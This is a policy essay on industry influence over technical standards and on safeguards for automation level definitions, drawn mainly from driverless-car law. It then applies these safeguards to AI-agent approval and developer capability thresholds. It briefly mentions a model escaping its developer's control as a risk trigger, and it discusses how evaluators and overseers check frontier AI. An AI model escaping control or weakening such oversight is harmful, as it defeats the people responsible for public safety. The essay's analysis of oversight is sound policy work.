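Small Business Standards, ETUC, ANEC and ECOS have seats on JTC 21 but no vote. Critics can fairly call the seats token, although some of the groups do real work. Small Business Standards leads the group drafting the standards on risk and quality management, and ETUC has led a task group on inclusiveness since 2023. ANEC has experts in every working group, while ECOS mostly monitors. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts.

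Funding gets these organisations onto a committee more easily than it sustains their work there. A participant from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the committee's documents. ETUC's representative described collecting feedback while attending meetings as a full-time job. Organisations that can take part in JTC 21 also have no automatic right to join SC 42, where many of the texts begin. The best-funded of the four seats represents small companies, which may share larger ones' interest in light requirements, so it does not necessarily balance industry.

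### Free access to the text

In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in the *Public.Resource.Org* case that the public has an overriding interest in reading harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. EN 18286 has been a harmonised standard since October 2026. Standards bodies object that they pay for their work partly by selling the documents.

Access helps a buyer or journalist compare a product with the standard its maker claims to meet, but it comes too late to affect the drafting. In a 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the court had not decided whether the same interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

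### Lawsuits

Antitrust law is the only one of these safeguards that can make a company pay damages for manipulating a standard, as it did with Allied Tube. It also gives plaintiffs access to internal documents, which no committee rule does.

Justice Powell objected that triple damages could ruin a nonprofit standards body. A 2004 US law largely addressed this concern by limiting liability to actual damages for standards bodies that register their activities with the government. The companies on their committees still risk triple damages.

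But antitrust law offers little help against an undemanding definition that suits every large developer, because such a definition excludes no competitor. Someone harmed by a badly supervised system can sue over the product, but will struggle to show that the definition caused an antitrust injury.

### When a company drafts its own oversight

A company can also bypass standards committees and take its proposals directly to legislators. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill on advanced AI that Anthropic had been showing to members of the US Congress.

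Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine each developer and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

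The last condition leaves a gap, because an evaluator could receive the full fee for a damning report and never get another contract from that developer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence. The government would have to prove the imminent risk in court, and the bill would override some state laws.

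In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He argued that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, and could forestall stronger rules later. Whether it would make a model harder to stop depends on how a court would read the law. Congress has never created a licensing system for AI models, but a statute that allows officials to block a model only on narrow grounds could prevent them from using broader powers they already have.

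Anthropic's explanations differed. In October a spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had promoted since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, told critics that congressional offices had wanted to know what those ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped would become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that when a company circulates a bill, people understand it to be asking for what the bill contains.

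In December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the text was not even a first draft and that he had never read it, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). He took responsibility for two mistakes, that the text looked like a complete bill and that its wording on state laws was too broad. His account is hard to reconcile with that of the spokesperson, who had presented the text as something for Congress to act on.

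Amodei also said that he had personally drafted several alternative structures for California's SB 1047, written most of the letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor. Companies rarely give such frank accounts of their actions outside a lawsuit. Some readers were angry that the head of a private company had designed laws for his own industry, and accused him of seeking control over who may develop AI.

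Amodei said Anthropic had pushed for laws stronger than California's SB 53 in five other states and had helped pass the country's strongest one, in Illinois. That record doesn't fit a simple account of industry capture, because a company that only wanted weak rules would not support such laws. Anthropic might have supported them because it could meet strict rules more easily than its rivals or because it believed they were necessary, and the bills alone are not enough to tell which. Either way, the federal draft as written could have overridden some of the state protections the company had supported.

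Publication changed the draft faster than any committee procedure would have. By 20 October, four days after Politico published the draft, Anthropic had said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. A JTC 21 member who finds a similar flaw in a working draft is not supposed to show the draft to anyone outside the process until the enquiry begins.

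## Requirements that would keep a level from approving unsafe designs

A balanced committee can still write a bad category. The British government, not the cladding industry, defined Class 0 and then weakened it. So even when everyone trusts its writers, a level taxonomy needs safeguards that keep a product from looking safe merely because it has a level. Legislators, regulators and engineers have tried or proposed six such safeguards, mostly for cars.

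### Levels assigned by testing

J3016 classifies a feature by what its maker intends, but a level could instead depend on what the feature does in a test. Koopman's proposed Level 2+ can be tested this way because an inspector can see whether a car turns at intersections.

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not let a vehicle qualify as self-driving on its maker's intention alone. To pass the Act's "self-driving test", a vehicle must be designed to travel autonomously and must be able to do so safely and legally on the roads and in the conditions in question. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is watching it or the road in order to step in at once.

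The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, explains how officials could judge the other half. Most of its ten principles describe behaviour an examiner can look for, such as anticipating hazards and adjusting to the weather. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already adapted its examiners' methods for automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority is considering benchmarking automated lane keeping against a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

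The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials are too small to show whether a car meets one. A target for deaths would be the hardest to test. *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) puts the US average at about one death per 100 million miles. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that its car was no worse than average. Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, had covered 56.7 million miles by January 2025, but it could already report 85% fewer serious-injury crashes because serious injuries are much more common than deaths.

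The main weakness of testing is that a product can do well in the test and badly in use, as cigarettes did. A useful test of a supervised car would have to include ordinary owners who have had months to get used to it. A good average can also hide a problem. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated car must not only reduce total risk but also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and avoid driving negligently. The definition of a level still has to state who should be held responsible for a crash, because no road test can determine that.

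### Minimum requirements for each level

A regulator can keep the levels and add conditions to them. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has done this in two regulations that participating countries use to approve new vehicle types. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers assisted driving at Level 2, and *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system.

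| | Regulation 171 (assisted) | Regulation 157 (automated) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is driving | The driver, throughout | The system, while it is on |
| Attention | The system must monitor the driver and warn an inattentive one | The driver may look away, but screens showing other content switch off when the system asks the driver to take over |
| If the driver does not respond | The car comes to a safe stop | The car performs a manoeuvre to minimise risk, such as stopping |
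| Limits on use | The maker must list the system's limits, and justify any that the system cannot detect | Only roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between directions |
| Evidence | An audit, track and road tests, and monitoring of cars in use | An audit, track and road tests, and a recorder that shows how the system and driver interacted |

J3016 requires none of these protections at Level 2, and at Level 3 it does not require the car to stop itself. Regulation 157 requires roughly the design that Inagaki and Sheridan preferred, in which either the system or a human is always driving.

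UNECE identifies the systems in Regulation 171 as SAE Level 2 and then adds duties. Its Regulation 157 doesn't mention the levels. Koopman considers this a strength because he thinks no government should write them into safety rules.

In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), Koopman objects that the ten seconds Regulation 157 gives a driver to take over will not be enough in complex situations at higher speeds. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. UNECE has since raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which the car covers 361 metres, for systems that can change lanes while bringing the car to a stop. If the driver doesn't respond in time, the system stops the car, which makes a late response less dangerous, though stopping in a motorway lane has its own risks.

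Koopman also points out that a Level 3 car that could always reach a safe stop, whatever went wrong, would be capable of Level 4 under SAE's definition. A strict enough minimum requirement can therefore eliminate a level without anyone saying so. That may be the right result, but the committee should decide it openly.

Another objection is that a minimum easily becomes a target. According to ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way for the roll out*, Regulation 171 systems must sound an alarm when a driver looks away for five seconds. A driver who glances up every four seconds could avoid the alarm unless the rule also specifies how long a glance must last. Koopman would require "effective" monitoring without naming a technology, which leaves room for better methods but means somebody has to decide what counts as effective.

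### One legal test instead of a ladder

People can easily read six numbered levels as a ranking. Under British law, the only test is whether a feature can drive safely and legally without anyone watching. A minister, not the maker, decides whether it can, and must specify where and in what circumstances that decision applies.

An approved feature belongs to one of two types, depending on whether someone in the vehicle must be able to take control. If a feature can ask that person to take over, it must allow enough time, keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. A named company with a good reputation and sound finances must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The minister can suspend approval if the vehicle breaks a traffic law, and must keep a public register of approvals.

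The Act also restricts marketing. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous driving", to market a vehicle to British users unless the government has approved it as self-driving, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Tesla therefore probably could not market a supervised system in Britain as "Full Self-Driving", even with "(Supervised)" after it. "Autopilot" and "Level 2++" are not on the list, so prosecutors would have to rely on a broader offence that covers any marketing likely to confuse people about whether a car can drive itself.

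It is too early to know whether the system works. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under an earlier 2018 Act. Permits for driverless taxi and bus services became available in May 2026, but much of the approval process needs further regulations.

Even a yes-or-no test needs a standard, and companies can influence it. The 2024 Act says that automated vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. In its 2026 draft, the department set the standard at that minimum. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought it too low, while industry respondents said that nobody could define or measure a higher one and that it would not match emerging international rules. The department largely agreed with industry and added that a stricter standard could delay cars that might save lives. These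 reasons are respectable, and a careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, who is sometimes drunk or distracted. But the department's reply would be stronger if it had tried to write a higher standard before concluding that nobody could measure it.

The bigger problem is that all products that don't pass get the same label. A car that handles whole journeys under supervision is "not self-driving", and so is a car with ordinary cruise control. This leaves Koopman's Level 2 loophole open, so supervised cars need their own rules, such as those in Regulation 171.

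In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, Koopman (2021) proposes leaving the SAE levels to engineers and describing cars to the public by what the person has to do.

| Mode | The person's job | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drive, with some help | The person |
| Supervised | Watch the road and take over at once if needed | The person, unless the car does something that a reasonable driver could not correct |
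| Automated | Look after passengers and cargo, but not the driving | Not the person |
| Autonomous | None | Not the person |
| Road testing | Supervise a prototype, after special training | The organisation running the test |

Koopman puts Level 3 under "supervised" because a car that barely meets SAE's definition can still leave a person to handle a sudden mechanical failure. His road-testing mode covers prototypes that companies call Level 2. In the same guide, he argues that ordinary owners cannot safely supervise a car that makes turns at intersections, and that such a car is probably a test vehicle.

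His proposal to define Level 2+ and regulate it with Level 3 was partly a concession to the fact that many people already owned cars like that by 2024. He called it the most urgent and viable way to improve oversight in the near to medium term. If legislators adopted it, he would expect the car to manage the driver's attention and stay safe for ten seconds, thirty seconds or sometimes longer while the driver re-engaged.

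The modes are clearer than the levels about what a person must do, but they don't by themselves prevent the approval of unsafe designs. Unless a regulator enforced Koopman's condition that monitoring be effective, "supervised" would cover a car with almost no monitoring as well as one with excellent monitoring. His dividing line still lacks a comparison of crash rates between cars that can make turns and cars that cannot.

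### A safety case for the particular use

A level describes how work is divided between a person and a system, and a safety case has to show why that division is safe in a particular place. A shuttle that runs at 25 mph on a military base and a lorry that drives itself on a motorway could both be Level 4. The shuttle's maker might argue that the vehicle can stop within a few metres wherever it is. The lorry's maker couldn't make that argument and would need evidence about braking distances, tyre failures and stopped traffic.

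UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for a safety case. In his 2023 testimony to Congress, Koopman, the standard's primary author, asked the government to make companies follow it and four other industry standards on subjects such as cybersecurity and road testing. The US Department of Transportation had proposed something similar in late 2020. Compliance was still voluntary when Koopman testified, and he described a "near vacuum" of rules on the safety of the software that drives the car.

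A planned UN regulation on automated driving would require manufacturers to submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. The Department for Transport expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. In medicine, Liu and Liu want hospitals to write an "autonomy safety case" for each deployment, linking the actions an AI system is allowed to take to evidence from that setting and to the risks that remain. They say their examples do not show that delegating clinical actions is safe, and that independent researchers still need to test how well the scheme works.

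Koopman's proposal relies on standards that industry helped to write, so it may seem an odd remedy for industry influence. He argues that other industries with life-critical software, such as aviation, have found no other workable way to make that software safe. A standard that demands evidence is also harder to satisfy than a list of definitions. But he would let companies certify their own compliance, so the safeguard would depend on the independent assessment he also recommends.

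A company can still mislead an assessor, as Boeing's pilots misled the FAA by not telling it that MCAS had changed. The company chooses what goes into its safety case and knows which tests it left out. Britain's 2024 Act deals with part of this problem by letting the minister demand documents from an approved company and require it to make employees available for questioning. A company that supplies false information in response commits an offence. These powers help only if officials know enough to ask the right questions.

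### Liability for foreseeable inattention

Manufacturers know that people stop paying attention to reliable machines. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman want the law to reflect this. Under their plan, summarised in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023), a court would treat the car's software as a "computer driver" and compare its behaviour with that of a reasonable human driver. If the software ran a red light and hit someone, the manufacturer would be liable for negligence, as a person would be. The victim would not have to find a defect in the code.

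Cars that share the driving with a person need extra rules. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) divides driving into testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional modes. A statute would define when a person's conduct counts as contributory negligence in each mode, so that a manufacturer could not avoid liability simply by blaming the person. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) adds a grace period after a takeover request, during which the person cannot be at fault. Drivers would still have to intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know that they should.

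After a crash involving an inattentive supervisor, Koopman would ask whether the monitoring system detected the inattention and whether the car then acted to reduce the risk. In the fatal Ford crash in Philadelphia, the camera probably missed the phone, and in the one in San Antonio, the system's warnings did not prevent the crash. Either finding would give a court a reason to examine the design as well as the driver, though neither would excuse driving drunk through a work zone.

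A similar problem arises in criminal law. *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) describes a car that runs a red light and kills someone without first asking the person inside to take over. The manufacturer may have told that person not to watch the road. In Britain, the 2024 Act would protect the person in charge of an approved vehicle from prosecution. They would lose this protection if they let a takeover request expire, unless the offence results from the vehicle's failure to deal safely with the lack of response. No court is likely to test the rule until the government approves some vehicles.

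Some drivers might be careless if the manufacturer pays for crashes, which is the usual objection to making it liable, but people in a car already have a strong reason to avoid crashing it. A manufacturer, unlike a driver, can respond to liability by improving the warnings on every car it sells. It also holds the monitoring data, so it can more easily prove that a driver ignored a fair warning than an injured pedestrian can prove the opposite.

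A more serious objection is that manufacturers might withdraw a useful feature because they cannot predict how juries will judge it. Fixed grace periods and clear rules on monitoring would reduce that uncertainty. They would also need updating as research on drivers changed. Otherwise, crash victims could have no claim because the car met an outdated rule.

### Review dates and changes

A reasonable rule can become dangerous after products change, as the cigarette test did when manufacturers added ventilation holes. Britain's Act requires the minister to publish a report every 12 months, beginning with the first approval, on how approved vehicles perform.

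The Act has weaker safeguards against changes to the standard itself. Both Houses of Parliament must vote for the first statement of safety principles, but a later revision takes effect after 40 days unless one House votes against it, so it could be easier to loosen the principles than to adopt them. The minister must still aim for the safety of a careful and competent driver and consult businesses, road users and road safety groups, but the Act doesn't require an independent assessment of what a revision would do.

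The question arose within two years for Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024 and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists an April 2026 proposal to allow hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads. The proposal also includes new safety management duties, and a related entry describes a plan for continuous, data-based review. Hands-free driving may be acceptable with a good camera, but an outside assessor could have checked this first, using crash and monitoring data from cars already on the road.

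The requirement should apply only to loosening a rule. A regulator that discovers a danger needs to be able to tighten a rule at once, and can correct an overreaction later.

People often miss review dates when nothing happens as a result. The international version of J3016 is already years overdue for revision. If a review is late, a better default than automatic expiry is for the existing rule to stay in force and for the committee to publish its reasons for the delay. Any proposed loosening would then have to wait for the review. Automatic expiry would force a decision, but companies that wanted no rule would only have to prolong the argument until the rule lapsed.

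### A rewritten approver level

The approver level for AI agents illustrates what these safeguards would add to a definition. At this level, the agent does the work and a person accepts or rejects certain actions. In a hypothetical case, a company's agent makes 1,000 payment requests a day, 1% of which are harmful. One employee reviews them all and catches 60% of the harmful ones. The employee would stop 6 of the 10 harmful requests each day and approve the other 4, which adds up to about 1,000 harmful payments in a working year of 250 days.

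The agent meets the original definition of the approver level because it always asks for approval. But over an eight-hour day, the employee has less than 29 seconds to review each request. The table shows how a committee could rewrite the level for payments.

| | Original definition | Rewritten definition |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | None | The approver and any automatic checks together stop at least 90% of harmful payments in an unannounced test |
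| Workload | No limit | At most 200 requests per approver per day |
| If nobody answers | The agent waits for a decision | The payment does not go through, and after 24 hours the request goes to a second approver |
| Who is liable | Not settled | The company using the agent pays for harmful payments that its approver misses. The developer pays if the agent fails to ask when it should |

If the approver caught 90% of harmful payments, one would get through each day instead of four. The company in the example would not qualify. It could hire four more approvers, so that each handled 200 requests, and hope that the extra time made them more accurate. It could also let the agent make 800 routine payments without asking and send only the other 200 to the existing employee.

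Letting the 800 routine payments through without review could do more harm than good. Suppose the employee catches 80% of harmful requests at the lower workload. If one of the routine payments is harmful, the employee sees the other nine harmful payments and misses 1.8 on average, so 2.8 go through each day. If four of the routine payments are harmful, the employee sees six and misses 1.2, so 5.2 go through. The required catch rate must therefore cover every payment, including those that nobody reviews. In the first case, an automatic check that stopped 70% of the remaining harmful payments would reduce the total from 2.8 to 0.84, which is low enough to qualify.

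An outside tester could measure the rate by adding five fake harmful payments a day for 60 working days, spread across the routine payments and those that need approval. If the company stopped 280 of the 300, its measured rate would be 93%, and its true rate would probably be between 90% and 96%. Adding many more each day would finish the test sooner but make the approver more watchful. The tester should choose the fakes, because the company would be tempted to make them easy to catch.

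The rewritten level has weaknesses. A $20 mistake and a $2 million mistake count the same in a catch rate, so large payments may need a second approval. Employers could use the results to punish individual approvers for failures caused by their workload. The 90% figure is also arbitrary. A committee would have to set it using evidence about what attentive people can achieve and how much harm an uncaught mistake does, and a hospital would need a different figure for prescriptions.

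### Using the safeguards for capability thresholds

Most of the safeguards could also apply to the thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks, though some would need changes.

| Safeguard | How it would apply to a capability threshold |
|---|---|
| Tested behaviour | Developers already test their models. An outsider would choose some of the tests and the pass marks |
| Minimum requirements | The developer would publish the safeguards for each threshold before any model reached it |
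| Yes-or-no approval | An authority would approve or refuse a release, but the developer could still use the model internally |
| Safety case | The developer would write separate cases for internal use, public release and release of the model's weights |
| Liability for foreseeable lapses | The developer would answer for predictable misuse that weak safeguards allowed |
| Review and outside assessment | The developer could tighten a threshold at once, but would need an assessment before loosening it |

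The easiest requirement to add would be an outside assessment before a developer loosens its framework, because developers already publish their frameworks and explain major changes. It would have covered OpenAI's decision in 2025 to stop tracking persuasion and Anthropic's in 2026 to drop its promise to hold back a model regardless of what its rivals did. An assessor might have supported either change, but the public would have had an opinion from outside the company.

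Publishing minimum requirements in advance would have given outsiders a standard against which to check OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

Liability rules are harder to carry over from cars to AI models. A carmaker can predict that a driver will look away, but an AI model may contribute to harm through a chain of other companies and users. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or restrict the model, so a rule for foreseeable misuse would have to focus on the decision to release them.

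As of 2026, outsiders such as the European Commission, the state of California, testing companies like Irregular, and the assessors working inside OpenAI can do parts of the checking. None of them has both full access to the evidence and the final decision on whether a model has crossed a developer's own threshold. Evaluators also depend on developers for access and future work. A public body could reduce that dependence by choosing the evaluator and collecting the fee from the developer.

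A law that named particular tests could backfire, because developers might have to keep using them after they stopped working. OpenAI, for example, might still have to use the flawed biology test it dropped if a law had named it. It would be safer for the law to specify the danger and the required level of protection, and let an independent body replace the tests. A developer could then propose a better test but could not change the test or the pass mark on its own just before a release.

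The cost of outside assessments could also favour large companies. A hypothetical $2 million assessment would take 0.02% of the revenue of a developer with $10 billion, but 10% of the revenue of a startup with $20 million. The large developer might then support strict rules partly because they kept the startup out. Exempting small companies would solve the cost problem but leave the same gap as the revenue test in California's law. Regulators could instead screen every developer's models with cheap tests, require the full assessment only for models that came close to a threshold, and charge fees in proportion to revenue.
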